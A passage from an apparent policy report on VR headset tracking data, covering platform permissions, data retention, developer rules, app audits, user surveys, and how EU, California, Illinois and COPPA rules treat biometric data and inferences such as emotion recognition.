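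Wearers can turn off hand and body tracking for the whole headset. Cheng, Sim and colleagues (2025) compared the Quest Pro with Apple's Vision Pro and Microsoft's HoloLens 2 in *User Comprehension and Comfort with Eye-Tracking and Hand-Tracking Permissions in Augmented Reality*. When they last checked, in May 2024, any Quest app could read the hand skeleton without a further prompt once hand tracking was on.

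Face tracking on a Quest also requires microphone permission, because Meta's software uses sound to help track the face. An app that uses face tracking only to animate a mouth therefore also gets access to the wearer's voice. In the escape room study, voice was the best indicator of participants' sex.

The Quest permissions cover only apps that run on the headset itself. Meta tells developers that the permissions don't apply to an app that runs on a separate computer and connects to the headset through Link, Meta's streaming system.

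Apple limits the sensor data that Vision Pro apps receive. According to Apple's *Eyes, Hands & Privacy* (12 December 2025), an app must ask permission to read the structure and movement of the wearer's hands. Most apps don't need to ask, because the headset's software detects where the wearer looks and when they tap their fingers, then sends the app the resulting selection. Apps never receive gaze data. An Apple engineer explains in the developer forum thread *When is full hand tracking available on Vision Pro?* that an app must also open an immersive space before it can receive hand data.

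The Vision Pro also films the wearer's face to build a Persona, a realistic likeness for video calls. The data used to build it stays on the device, but Apple's *Persona & Privacy* explains that FaceTime sends the Persona to everyone on the call, so they can see the wearer's expressions much as in an ordinary video call.

Google's undated *Understand permissions for XR* lists runtime permissions for hand, face and eye tracking on Android XR. Eye tracking has two permissions, one for low-precision data that can animate an avatar and one for precise gaze. The hand permission covers joint positions, joint speeds and a model of the hand's surface.

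Jarin and colleagues audited popular apps on SteamVR, Valve's platform for PC VR games, and found that none needed a runtime permission. *A Multi-Store Privacy Measurement of Virtual Reality App Ecosystem* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Pico has its own permission for face tracking.

| Platform | Hand joints | Facial expression | Eye gaze | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Quest | One switch for the whole headset | Each app must ask | Each app must ask | May 2024 for hands; face and eyes undated |
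| Apple Vision Pro | Each app must ask | Animates a Persona | Apps never receive it | December 2025 for hands and eyes; Persona undated |
| Android XR | Each app must ask | Each app must ask | Each app must ask | Undated |
| SteamVR | No request | No request | No request | 2026 |

The table leaves out head and controller data because neither Google's list nor Meta's reference includes a permission for it. A permission request would serve little purpose, since every VR game needs this data and users would have to agree in order to play. The permission system therefore doesn't limit access to data from the group of sensors that researchers have studied most.

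### What leaves the headset

Meta explains what happens to tracking data in two notices, the *Hand and Body Privacy Notice*, effective 24 February 2025, and the *Natural Facial Expressions Privacy Notice*, effective 5 September 2025. The camera images stay on the headset, but the numbers the software computes from them may leave it.

| Data | Where Meta processes it | How long Meta keeps it |
|---|---|---|
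| Images of the hands, body and face | Headset | Deletes them immediately after processing |
| Body proportions; positions of the body and fingers | Headset or Meta's servers | Up to a year on servers, unlinked from the account after 45 days, except for users in Illinois and Texas |
| Hand size | Headset or Meta's servers | Up to 90 days on servers; up to three years on the headset if storage is on |
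| Facial expression weights | Headset or Meta's servers | Overwrites them in real time |

Illinois and Texas have their own laws on biometric data. Crash logs, which can contain recent body or face data, are an exception to the retention periods in the table. Meta keeps them until it no longer needs them for the service or the user deletes the account.

Meta describes estimated hand size as a number such as 1, on a scale that might run from 0.5 to 1.5. This supports the earlier reading that the software scales one standard hand to fit each user. Meta argues that this kind of data "is not unique to you" because many other people have the same estimated hand size.

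It is reasonable to argue that hand size doesn't identify a person because many people share each size. The argument is much weaker for movement, since the rotation of one hand can be enough to recognise a player. It also fails as a defence against attribute inference, which relies on people sharing traits. A model can guess someone's sex from hand size only because many people share each size and more of the people with large hands are men.

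Unlinking the data from an account after 45 days has a similar weakness. It removes the name, but someone with another recording of the same person can sometimes use their movement to restore it. Meta says it keeps this data to diagnose and fix tracking problems, and a recording detailed enough to show why tracking failed may also be detailed enough to recognise the wearer.

In *Meta Quest Disclosure*, updated on 12 August 2025, Meta (2025) says the headset continuously generates data, in amounts that depend on the sensors and apps in use. Meta has collected some of this data for several years. Android Authority's *Meta Quest headsets to start collecting 'anonymized' data after next update (Update)* (2024) reported that Meta had emailed Quest owners about plans to collect data on hand and body movement, eye tracking and their surroundings. Meta told the site that users could choose whether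 to share identifiable data.

Apple, by contrast, says that the eye and hand measurements the Vision Pro takes during setup never leave the device and that the company can't access them. Cheng and colleagues also report that Apple has acknowledged that what people look at, and for how long, could reveal their thought processes. This is an unusually direct admission from a platform, and Apple responded by withholding gaze data from apps rather than asking users to share it.

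A platform's promises matter less once data reaches an outside developer. Meta warns users in both of its notices that it doesn't control how third-party apps use, store or share the data they receive.

### What Meta forbids developers to do

Meta's *Developer Data Use Policy* (2026), updated on 2 July 2026, governs sensor data under the name "Device User Data". This includes the headset's position and the numbers computed from the hands, body, face and eyes. Developers may use it to run or improve their app for the person who supplied the data, to produce statistics that don't identify anyone, and to comply with the law.

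Developers may not sell the data or use it for advertising. They also may not send it to Meta's own advertising tools, or combine it with data from elsewhere unless the policy specifically allows this. Meta also forbids them to use it to identify people, and gives gait recognition technology as an example.

The rule that comes closest to covering attribute inference prohibits developers from using the data to profile or discriminate "in a manner that disadvantages people" because of their race, religion, age, sex, disability, medical condition or another protected characteristic. This appears to forbid harmful profiling but not inferring the characteristic itself. The rule also expressly allows developers to use a user's age group to improve that user's experience, if the law permits it.

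Suppose a developer trains a model to guess which players are anxious. Using the guesses to choose adverts would break the ban on advertising. Meta would probably allow a horror game to use them to leave out its worst scenes, if the game's privacy policy described the practice. Raising prices for anxious players would be hard to defend as an improvement to their experience, and might also count as a disadvantage based on a medical condition. Guesses about personality are a less clear case, because extraversion isn't on the list of protected characteristics, but the limits on what the data can be used for still apply.

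These rules are hard to enforce. Meta says it will review apps at least once a year, and it can remove an app or end a developer's access. It can also require a developer to list the outside companies that receive user data from it, with the types and volume of data shared. But Meta's right to inspect a developer's computers and records covers only "Meta Horizon User Data", such as user IDs, email addresses and profile pictures, which Meta defines separately from sensor data. The audit clause therefore gives Meta no explicit power to check what a developer did with sensor data such as hand movements.

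### What audits of apps have found

In *OVRseen* (2022), Rahmadi Trimananda and others captured and decrypted the network traffic of 140 apps on a Quest 2 and compared it with the apps' privacy policies. They found that about 70% of the data flows, each a type of data sent from an app to a destination, were not properly disclosed in the app's policy. They also judged that 69% of the flows served purposes unrelated to the app's core function. The study came before Meta sold a headset with face tracking, so it provides little evidence of how apps handle facial data now.

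*VPVet* (2024), a study of VR privacy policies, groups their failings into three kinds. Some policies are hard to find, some don't explain how the app handles data in VR, and others are vague or inaccurate. Inaccurate policies include those that say the app collects more data than it does. A developer may overstate collection to be legally safe, but this makes the policy a poor guide for anyone choosing between apps.

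Yan and colleagues looked at 6,565 apps in the Oculus (Meta's former VR brand), Pico, Viveport, Microsoft and PlayStation stores. They report that 21.5% of the apps had no valid privacy policy and a third did not declare their use of sensitive data. They also found that 30% of the policies had too little detail and 34% had no content specific to VR.

The researchers also examined the code of 802 free apps from the Oculus and Pico stores. Almost a fifth accessed sensitive VR data without declaring it properly. The researchers analysed the code without running it, so they could tell that these apps were able to read the data, but not whether the apps sent it to anyone. Paid apps might behave differently, since their developers have another source of income.

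In a smaller study, Jarin and colleagues manually audited 20 popular apps from the Oculus and SteamVR stores. None of the SteamVR apps disclosed sensor data collection in their privacy policies. Quest users could see more about data collection than SteamVR users and had more control over it.

Several of the Quest apps disclosed data collection that fit their purpose. Social apps collected data from all four sensor groups to animate avatars, and rhythm apps collected only body motion. Jarin and colleagues found the facial and eye tracking listed by Virtual Desktop and "Meta Horizon Workstation" harder to justify. The second name probably refers to Horizon Workrooms, Meta's app for virtual meetings. If so, the criticism of that app seems unfair, because people in a meeting have an obvious use for an avatar with a moving face.

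The advertising disclosures are more worrying. In the audit, some object-handling apps (a group that includes Job Simulator and Lost Recipes) either had no privacy disclosures or said they collected data for advertising and shared it with third parties. Pavlov VR and Shuttle Commander also disclosed using data for marketing, though Shuttle Commander did so only for its own products. Jarin and colleagues don't report which data these statements covered. They could refer to something ordinary, such as using an email address to send a newsletter, or to using body motion to choose adverts, which would break Meta's current rules.

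### What a permission prompt leaves out

When a permission prompt asks for access to "hand tracking", most people will probably think of grabbing things and pressing buttons. The term doesn't suggest that a developer might use the data to guess their age or whether they are anxious. Store pages also leave out this possibility. Meta's *Learn about App Privacy data types* explains eye tracking to users by its benefits, such as more natural eye contact for the avatar and a sharper picture.

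Apple tells users more about hand data. Its permission request says that the app will have access to the approximate size and shape of their hands as well as their movements. Vision Pro developers can add their own explanation to the request. AppleInsider describes one prompt that gives the purpose as recognising a heart gesture. This explains the app's use of the data well, but doesn't mention what else the data could reveal.

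Whatever test the law applies, people would need to know about an inference to meaningfully consent to it. An honest request might read, "This app will use your hand movements to estimate your age and whether you are anxious. These estimates are often wrong." But a developer could describe only the inferences it had already planned, and someone else could analyse the same recordings years later with a better model.

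Listing every possible inference wouldn't work either. Jarin and colleagues tested 29 attributes with four sensor groups, and asking users about each combination separately would require 116 checkboxes.

A stated purpose is more practical because it can rule out inferences that nobody has thought of yet. If an app may use facial data only to animate an avatar, it may not use the data to guess age, anxiety or anything else. The purpose has to be narrow, because "to improve your experience" could cover animating an avatar's smile, making a horror game gentler or showing people the products they are most likely to buy.

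Users also need a real chance to refuse. Meta lets Quest Pro users deny an app their facial data, and an avatar can then move its mouth in response to the microphone. Turning off hand tracking, by contrast, affects every app. The UK version of Meta's policy refers to users who "choose to enable" hand and body tracking, while the US version omits those words.

Users who refuse head and controller tracking can't play. Similarly, a Beat Saber player can keep a recording private only by staying off public leaderboards. Players may not feel they are giving up much privacy. In *Why User Studies and Participant Experience Reporting Matter for VR Motion Privacy?*, Ibragimov and Ragan (2026) suggest that people may treat VR motion more casually than surveillance footage of themselves.

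Withdrawing consent is harder than giving it. Switching off a permission stops the collection of new data but doesn't delete old recordings. Meta requires developers to delete a user's data on request and to provide an easy way to ask. But Meta defines sensor data as data that the developer obtains directly from the headset. A guess such as "probably anxious" comes from the developer's own model, so it isn't clear that the duty to delete covers it. Developers also can't delete copies that strangers have made of public recordings.

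### What people think a headset can do

Cheng and colleagues tested whether existing prompts inform people. They surveyed 280 US adults who had never used any of the three headsets. Each participant saw screenshots from one headset, with the maker's name hidden, and answered "true," "false" or "I don't know" to questions about eye and hand tracking.

People did fairly well on what the sensors were for, answering 53% of questions correctly for eyes and 58% for hands. On privacy, they scored 32% for eyes and 30% for hands, below the 50% expected from coin tosses. Many chose "I don't know", which counted as wrong, so the low scores don't mean that most people were misinformed.

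The answers about hand tracking by Quest apps show both kinds of problem. The correct answers are based on Cheng and colleagues' description of the headset as of May 2024.

| Statement | Correct answer | Right | Wrong | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The app needs your permission to access hand data | False | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| The app can keep the unprocessed image of your hand | False | 6% | 56% | 39% |
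| The app collects only your final selection, not your movements | False | 28% | 19% | 52% |
| The app can send hand data to an outside device | True | 34% | 11% | 55% |

Most participants thought that apps could keep images of their hands, which the Quest did not allow. Most also overestimated their protection, believing that an app would have to ask permission first. Correcting only one of these beliefs could make people's overall understanding worse. For example, someone who learned that apps don't get the images might worry less, while still believing that each app needs permission for everything else.

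Participants felt least comfortable with eye tracking on the Vision Pro, even though it was the only one of the three headsets that kept gaze data from apps. Comfort tended to be higher among people who felt better informed about privacy risks (a correlation of 0.60) and among those who were more confident that the device stored data securely (0.79). A company could therefore make people more comfortable with a reassuring prompt, without making their data any safer.

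The survey was limited because it showed prompts as screenshots on a computer rather than inside a headset, and experienced users might have scored higher. The questions covered what data an app could get and where that data could go, but not whether an app could infer age or anxiety from hand movements, which people would probably find harder to answer.

*Privacy in Immersive Extended Reality* (Hadan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 464 users of VR and related technologies about 18 scenarios. The researchers found that participants had limited awareness that the sensors could pick up involuntary signals of emotion, and concluded that this narrowed the range of steps they took to protect themselves. Someone who doesn't know that a headset can record a brief frown has no reason to look for the setting that turns off face tracking.

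Interview studies differ on how well users understand VR data collection. *More Modalities, More Problems* (2026) reports interviews with 23 people in VR about the Quest 2's permissions. Many of them didn't know how VR collects data or how much it tracks without any deliberate action by the wearer. *What are they gonna do with my data?* (Abhinaya and others, 2025) reports that 20 active VR users expected headsets to collect a wide range of data, including physiological data, and that their expectations largely matched what the technology can do.

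The difference may come from whom the researchers interviewed, since active users have had more time to think about their headsets. Even when they knew what a headset collected, vague policies left them to speculate about how companies used the data. Abhinaya and colleagues report that these users tried to protect themselves by choosing their device carefully, checking apps and avoiding some interactions. Even with these precautions, the headset's position still reveals a user's height.

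People also care about who gets the data. *PrivaCI in VR* (Kablo, Kleber and Arias Cabarcos, 2025) surveyed 1,198 people in Germany about whether different kinds of data sharing were acceptable, and found that consent and the recipient's identity were key factors. A permission prompt that names only the app therefore gives users too little information, because the data may also go to an analytics company, a game server and everyone else in the virtual room.

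Some users rely on their avatar for privacy. In *To Reveal or Conceal* (2025), Mattea Sim and others found that people from marginalised groups worried more about being devalued for their identity in virtual worlds, and that people who worried more about this were less inclined to reveal their identity in an avatar. But in a second study, participants were often uncomfortable when other people used avatars that changed their visible characteristics. The users with most reason to hide a characteristic may therefore also face criticism for hiding it.

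Motion data makes avatars a less reliable way to conceal personal traits. A woman who chooses a male avatar to avoid harassment can hide her sex from other users, but the app still receives the height of her headset and the movement of her hands. The app could easily infer her sex wrongly, but if she is short, a model that relies on height would probably get it right.

### Children and employees

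Someone else often makes these choices for children and employees. Meta's *Supplemental Meta Platforms Technologies Privacy Policy*, effective 21 October 2025, describes parent-managed accounts for children aged 10 to 12, though the ages vary by region (Meta, 2025). Meta asks for the parent's credit card details to confirm that an adult is giving consent.

A parent can enable hand and body tracking for a child but can't enable eye tracking or facial expression tracking. The child's account also has no advertising ID, which apps use to show more relevant adverts. These restrictions are stronger protection than a prompt because nobody can click past them. However, the positions of the head and controllers are still available, and they can reveal a child's height.

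The restrictions also depend on the child using the right account. The software may treat a child who borrows a parent's Quest Pro as an adult with face tracking switched on. Meta tells owners that they may let others use the feature only if those people have enabled it through their own accounts or the owner is their legal representative, but a parent who lends the headset to children is unlikely to have read this.

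An employee may be free to refuse a permission only in theory. If a company uses VR for compulsory training, refusing could mean failing the course. When an organisation manages an account, Meta lets it set some of the privacy settings. Meta may also share information with the organisation, such as the headset's approximate location, the apps installed on it and how the employee uses them.

Meta's examples of what it shares with employers don't include movement or facial data, but the wording doesn't rule them out. An employer could get movement data more directly by commissioning its own training app and receiving the data from the developer. Meta's notice for headsets that several employees share confirms that apps with hand and body tracking collect the resulting data.

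Meta requires apps in its store to have a public privacy policy, but a private business app needs to show its policy only to its users and potential users, so outsiders would have trouble checking the app. Meta's ban on profiling that disadvantages people still applies. A company that used a training app to guess which employees were anxious, and then passed them over for promotion, would be breaking Meta's rules if anxiety counted as a disability or medical condition, but those employees might never find out about the guess.

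### What companies say they do with the data

The experiments show what someone could infer, and policies and audits show what companies can access and what they admit to doing, but none of this establishes what a company actually infers. *OVRseen* tracked data leaving apps, *VPVet* assessed policies, Yan and colleagues added an analysis of code, and Jarin and colleagues read disclosures. None of these methods would detect an inference model that ran on a developer's server after motion data arrived there for a legitimate reason, such as animating an avatar.

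Meta says it uses hand, body and facial data to let people control apps, to animate avatars, and to keep these features working. But its broader policy lists "physical characteristics and movements" among the information Meta collects, and allows Meta, in general terms, to use information from its VR products for purposes that include advertising. A more specific passage on personalised content and adverts lists the user's profile and activity, such as apps and purchases, but not body movement.

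Read literally, the general sentence also covers movement data. That would allow Meta to use movement data for advertising, but it isn't evidence that the company does so. The narrower notices suggest that it doesn't, since they tie each type of tracking data to particular functions.

Meta has less need for some of these inferences than outsiders do, because it asks people for a date of birth when they open an account and records what they buy and when they use their headsets. An app developer may know only a username, and someone who downloads recordings from a leaderboard may not even know the player's country, so a rough guess at age or sex could be more useful to them.

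The developer of an ordinary game is bound by the platform's contract, but someone who takes recordings from a public leaderboard may never have signed one. Researchers have already inferred traits from such recordings and published their methods and error rates. A company that did the same privately would have no obvious reason to disclose it. Outsiders would need access to the company's models and records, a regulator's investigation, or an employee willing to talk to find out.

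## How privacy and AI law treats these inferences

A regulator can demand records that outsiders never see, but only if a law covers the sensor data or the inferences drawn from it. Legislators wrote privacy laws mostly with names, fingerprints and photographs in mind, so how those laws treat a list of joint positions depends heavily on their definitions.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers almost any handling of information about an identifiable person. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) gives Californians rights over information that larger businesses hold about them. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) requires companies to get written permission before they collect certain measurements of the body, and lets people sue companies that don't for $1,000 or more. Washington State's My Health My Data Act protects health information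 that falls outside medical privacy law. The EU's AI Act instead regulates what AI systems do.

### When sensor data counts as biometric

Under the GDPR and the CCPA, readings linked to a user's account are personal data whatever they show. Stricter rules can apply if the data counts as biometric, and the laws differ mainly in whether data must identify someone to meet that definition.

| Law | What makes data biometric | Does abstracted sensor data qualify? |
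|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Technical processing of physical or behavioural traits that allows unique identification | Probably, if it is detailed enough to recognise the wearer |
| CCPA | Physical or behavioural traits that someone uses, or intends to use, to establish identity | Only if the holder has that purpose |
| Illinois BIPA | A scan of hand or face geometry, or information based on one and used to identify a person | Body motion no; hands and face disputed |
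| Washington | Measured traits that identify a consumer, alone or with other data | Probably, if it is linked to an account or can identify the wearer |
| EU AI Act | Technical processing of physical or behavioural traits | Yes |

*BehaVR* identified nearly all of its 20 participants from facial expression data, so a company would struggle to argue that such data can't identify anyone. But the GDPR's strictest rules cover biometric data only when the purpose is to identify a person uniquely. A developer that uses facial expression data to guess whether a player is anxious doesn't need to identify the player, so it falls outside that rule. California's definition of biometric information also depends on purpose. The same recording could be ordinary personal information for a game developer that uses it to animate avatars, but biometric information for a company that buys it to recognise players.

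BIPA, the best-known American biometric law, lists the identifiers it covers instead of describing them generally: retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. It expressly excludes physical descriptions such as weight and height, and height is what a headset reveals most reliably.

Hand joints and facial weights are harder to classify. The headset's software analyses pictures of the hands and face, which seems to be a scan of their geometry, but the app receives only the joints and weights. If Meta's software fits the same standard hand to everyone and changes only its overall size, the joint data contain very little of the wearer's own hand geometry. The headset's maker faces more legal risk than the app's developer because the maker's software does the scanning.

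In *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms* (2024), a US federal appeals court considered a similar question about face signatures, strings of numbers that Facebook had created from faces in uploaded photographs, including those of people who had no account. The court held that BIPA, Illinois's biometric privacy law, covers only data capable of identifying a person, and that the face signatures of non-users could not do so. The ruling helps a company whose abstracted data is too coarse to recognise anyone, but helps much less if researchers can recognise people from the data. Illinois courts are also free to interpret the law differently.

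The AI Act has the broadest definition of biometric data. Its *Article 3* uses nearly the same words as the GDPR but leaves out the part about unique identification. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* confirm in a footnote that the two definitions differ, and they treat body postures and movements as biometric data.

*Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis by the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, disputes this reading. Under Recital 14 of the AI Act, part of its explanatory preamble, biometric data should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR. If a court took this to mean that biometric data must be able to identify someone, some emotion recognition would fall outside the ban described below. Emotion recognition from headset data would probably still be covered, because the data can identify people, at least within the same app.

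Recordings without names may not count as personal data at all. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU Court of Justice confirmed that whether coded data is personal can depend on whether the company holding it has the means to identify the people behind it. Someone with an anonymous Beat Saber file could argue that the players are unidentifiable, but that argument is weaker if they can also download the public leaderboard's recordings, which come with usernames, and match the movements.

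### Whether the law protects a guess

The definition of personal information in the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) explicitly includes inferences that a business draws to create a profile of a consumer's characteristics, psychological trends, behaviour or abilities, among other things. California's attorney general said in a 2022 opinion that people who ask what a business knows about them are entitled to see inferences it generated itself. The business doesn't have to reveal the algorithm behind them if the algorithm is a trade secret.

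The right to delete inferences is weaker than the right to access them. The CCPA lets people delete information that a business collected from them, and a developer could argue that this covers a player's movements but not the label "anxious", which the developer produced itself. Meta's contract with developers leaves a similar gap.

California gives extra protection to sensitive information, which includes racial or ethnic origin and information that a business collects and analyses about someone's health. Age and sex don't count as sensitive. Consumers can tell a business to limit its use of sensitive information, but only if the business uses it to infer characteristics about them.

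Since January 2025 the sensitive list has also included neural data, which the statute defines as information from measuring the nervous system that is "not inferred from nonneural information". The BraveSpy system converts headset vibrations into artificial brain signals (EEG). If a company used this method, the resulting signals would apparently not count as neural data, however much they revealed, but they would still be personal information.

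Washington's law goes further on health. Its definition of consumer health data includes vital signs and health information that a company derives from non-health data, for example by machine learning. If a game company inferred early memory loss from a player's hand movements, that inference would be covered. The company would need the player's consent unless the inference was necessary for something the player had asked for. The law excludes people acting as employees, so it wouldn't protect workers if the same inference came from compulsory training.

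The GDPR has no separate category for inferences, but a guess about an identifiable person is personal data. Article 9 generally prohibits processing special categories of data, such as health, ethnic origin, political opinions and sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Age, sex and emotion are not special categories. A guess that someone has an anxiety disorder is health data, but a guess that they are nervous right now may be ordinary personal data.

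Case C-184/20 extended Article 9 to facts that data reveal indirectly. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required certain people to declare their interests, and the declarations published online could include the name of a spouse or partner. Readers can usually infer a person's sexual orientation from their partner's name. In August 2022 the EU Court of Justice held that publishing the names counted as processing special-category data, because readers could deduce a sensitive fact from them by comparison or reasoning.

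This reasoning, applied literally to VR, could make almost every recording sensitive. If body motion can reveal a health condition, a server that merely forwards it to other players could be processing health data. Earlier guidance from the European Data Protection Board, the body of EU privacy regulators, takes a narrower approach to video. Under that guidance, footage of a person in a wheelchair is not automatically special-category data, but it becomes so if somebody processes it to deduce a sensitive fact. The same approach would keep ordinary multiplayer games outside Article 9 but cover a hidden model that infers players' health. This reading is more workable, but the court has not yet had to choose between the two for motion data.

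### Whether a wrong guess counts

In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU Court of Justice held that Article 9 of the GDPR applies whether or not the sensitive information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. The case was about Meta's collection of data on people's visits to other websites and apps. The following year, in *Lindenapotheke*, the court treated online orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data. Customers might have been buying for somebody else, but the court required only a reasonable probability that the medicines were for them.

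These rulings set no minimum accuracy for inferences. An order for a particular medicine is fairly strong evidence about someone's health, whereas the Beat Saber model for mental conditions was only modestly better than guessing. But if a company records "mental health condition: yes" beside a player's name, the entry can harm that player even if the model was inaccurate. Poor accuracy is therefore a weak defence, and it may be a second breach, since the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and lets people have errors corrected.

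California's definition of an inference also includes assumptions, and the CCPA gives people a right to correct inaccurate information. But a player who wanted to remove a false label for anxiety would first have to discover it, and might then have to give the company true information about their mental health.

The AI Act's rules on emotion recognition also apply whether or not the inferences are accurate. The Act's preamble lists the unreliability of emotion recognition as one reason for restricting it.

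### Emotion recognition under the AI Act

The EU AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one "for the purpose of identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" from biometric data. Physical states such as pain and fatigue don't count as emotions. According to the European Commission's guidelines, detecting a smile counts as emotion recognition only if the system infers an emotion from it, such as happiness.

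An app that copies a smile onto an avatar therefore falls outside the definition. The restaurant films that switched scenes when a viewer's nose wrinkled probably fell within it, because the software treated the wrinkle as disgust. The distinction is sensible, but an inspector couldn't make it from the sensor data alone, since both apps receive the same weights.

The European Commission's online examples of biometric AI include a system that tracks players' posture, faces and gaze to measure excitement, anger or frustration and improve a game. This counts as emotion recognition, as does a smartwatch that infers its owner's mood, even if nobody else sees the result. Outside workplaces and education, such systems are legal but classed as "high-risk", so they must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy.

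Guesses about lasting traits come under the rules on biometric categorisation. *Article 5* of the European Union's AI Act (2024) bans systems that categorise individuals from biometric data to infer their race, politics, religion or philosophical convictions, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. Categorisation by other "sensitive or protected" attributes is high-risk, according to the Act's list of high-risk systems, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*. The Commission's examples of high-risk systems include one that infers disease from the way patients walk. In the same examples, guessing age or gender is neither banned nor high-risk in itself, because the GDPR doesn't class those traits as sensitive.

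| Guess from headset data | Treatment under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Race, political opinions, religion, sexual orientation | Banned, with narrow exceptions |
| Emotion at work or in education | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Emotion in a game at home | High-risk; the player must be told |
| Health condition | High-risk; the player must be told |
| Age or sex | Usually only a duty to tell the player |

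The ranking, including its "banned" row, bears little relation to how well headset data reveals each trait. Political orientation was one of the weaker inferences from Beat Saber, yet a company that sorted European players by it would be using a banned system. Age was one of the stronger inferences, and making it requires little more than a notice. This isn't a flaw if the aim is to prevent the worst uses.

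The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that whoever operates an emotion recognition or biometric categorisation system must tell the people exposed to it that it is in use, whether it runs live or on recordings. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and the maximum fine for breaching it is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Mondaq's *Part 2 AI Act Articles 50(3) and 50(4) Transparency Obligations* suggests that a game could give this notice in a prominent pop-up before play begins.

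The notice doesn't have to give the system's purpose, so it can contain very little information. "This game uses emotion recognition" might be enough, whether the developer wants to adjust the difficulty or sell more virtual items. The GDPR partly fills this gap by separately requiring companies to explain why they process personal data.

The high-risk duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier and postponed them for these systems to 2 December 2027. Lawmakers blamed delays in the technical standards companies need to comply.

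The postponement delays accuracy requirements as well as paperwork. Until December 2027, the Act allows a game to infer anger from its players' faces without meeting a standard of accuracy. A vendor that lawfully puts one unit of a model on the market before that date can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the high-risk duties, unless it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

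The Commission published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June. They won't be binding, but Jones Day expects regulators to use them as a benchmark (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026).

### A training app that scores stress

Suppose a company with staff in Dublin and San Diego buys a VR app for practising conversations with angry customers. The headset tracks each employee's face, and the app turns the facial weights into a stress score from 0 to 100, which it sends to human resources.

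In Dublin this is almost certainly illegal. The ban on inferring emotions at work has applied since 2 February 2025, and the AI Act's fines for banned practices, which can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, since that August. Four conditions must all hold:

- **Someone sells or uses the AI system.** The vendor does one and the employer does the other, so both are liable.
- **The system infers emotion from biometric data.** Facial weights are biometric data in the Commission's reading.
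- **It does so in a workplace or an educational institution.** The Commission's guidelines include virtual spaces, trainees, contractors and job applicants.
- **No medical or safety reason applies.** General monitoring of stress doesn't qualify, and nor does a system for spotting burnout or depression.

The Commission's guidelines list measuring employees' anxiety from their stress levels as a prohibited use. The vendor's best counterargument would be that stress is a physical state, like fatigue. The Act's examples of emotions include anger, shame and amusement but not stress, and the Future of Privacy Forum points out that the line between emotions and physical states is thin. The guidelines aren't binding, so a court could accept this argument, but a company relying on it would be taking a considerable risk.

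Changing who sees the score could make the app legal. The guidelines allow emotion recognition for personal training if the results don't reach HR and can't affect assessment, promotion or the working relationship. The company would still have to tell employees about the system, and it would count as high-risk from December 2027 unless the vendor had released it before then.

The safety exception lets an employer measure stress only where it would pose a specific danger, such as when someone operates dangerous machinery, and the employer may not reuse the data to judge performance. Stress while operating a simulated crane doesn't endanger anyone, so an employer would have difficulty relying on this exception for training in VR.

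The GDPR also applies. If the score counts as health data, the company needs an Article 9 exception, and consent is a poor one because employees may not feel free to refuse. In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded customer calls, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The authority based its order on ordinary privacy principles, without classifying the voice data as biometric.

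In San Diego, the CCPA doesn't ban the app. The law has fully covered employees since January 2023 if their employer is large enough, which usually means revenue above about $26 million a year. The facial weights probably aren't biometric information, because the company already knows who is wearing the headset and isn't using the weights to identify anyone. But the weights and the score are personal information, and the score is probably sensitive if it concerns mental health. Employees can therefore ask to see it, correct it and limit its use.

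Since 1 January 2026, California's privacy regulator has also required employers to carry out a risk assessment before they start using automated processing to infer employees' health, behaviour or performance by systematically observing them. From 1 January 2027, employers that use such technology to make significant decisions about matters like promotion must also give notice and, with some exceptions, a chance to opt out.

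These decision rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. They would cover software that rejected every promotion candidate with a score above 70. They wouldn't apply if a manager understood the score, weighed it against other evidence and had the authority to ignore it, even though an inaccurate score could still sway the manager's decision.

California's employment discrimination law could be a bigger obstacle. It allows medical and psychological examinations of employees only if they are job-related and necessary for the business, and regulations in force since October 2025 apply its rules to automated systems. If the stress score worked as a test for anxiety disorders, or was consistently worse for people with a disability that affects the face, the company could face a claim even if it had issued every privacy notice correctly.

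An office in Dublin has to show that its use of the app falls outside a ban, while an office in San Diego can usually use the same app if it assesses the risks, informs its staff and doesn't discriminate.

### Children's data in the United States

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. It applies to services aimed at children and to others that actually know a user is under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces COPPA, published an amended rule in April 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of it.

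The amended rule adds biometric identifiers to the definition of personal information if they can be used to recognise an individual automatically. Examples include handprints, facial templates and gait patterns. The FTC had also proposed including data derived from a child's voice, gait or face, wording that would have described abstracted sensor data well, but it dropped those words from the final version.

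Facial weights can still qualify as personal information if they are good enough to recognise a child. Like other information collected from the child, they also qualify when the operator combines them with an identifier such as an account number. When the FTC proposed the amendments, it declined to add inferred data as a separate category because COPPA concerns information collected *from* a child, but it noted that an inference could still be covered in combination with other personal information. For a game with user accounts, the gap in coverage is therefore smaller than it appears.

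The amended rule requires separate parental consent before a service discloses a child's data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. A multiplayer game can therefore send a child's movements to other players' headsets without this separate consent, but needs it to send them to an advertising company. Companies also may not keep children's data indefinitely.

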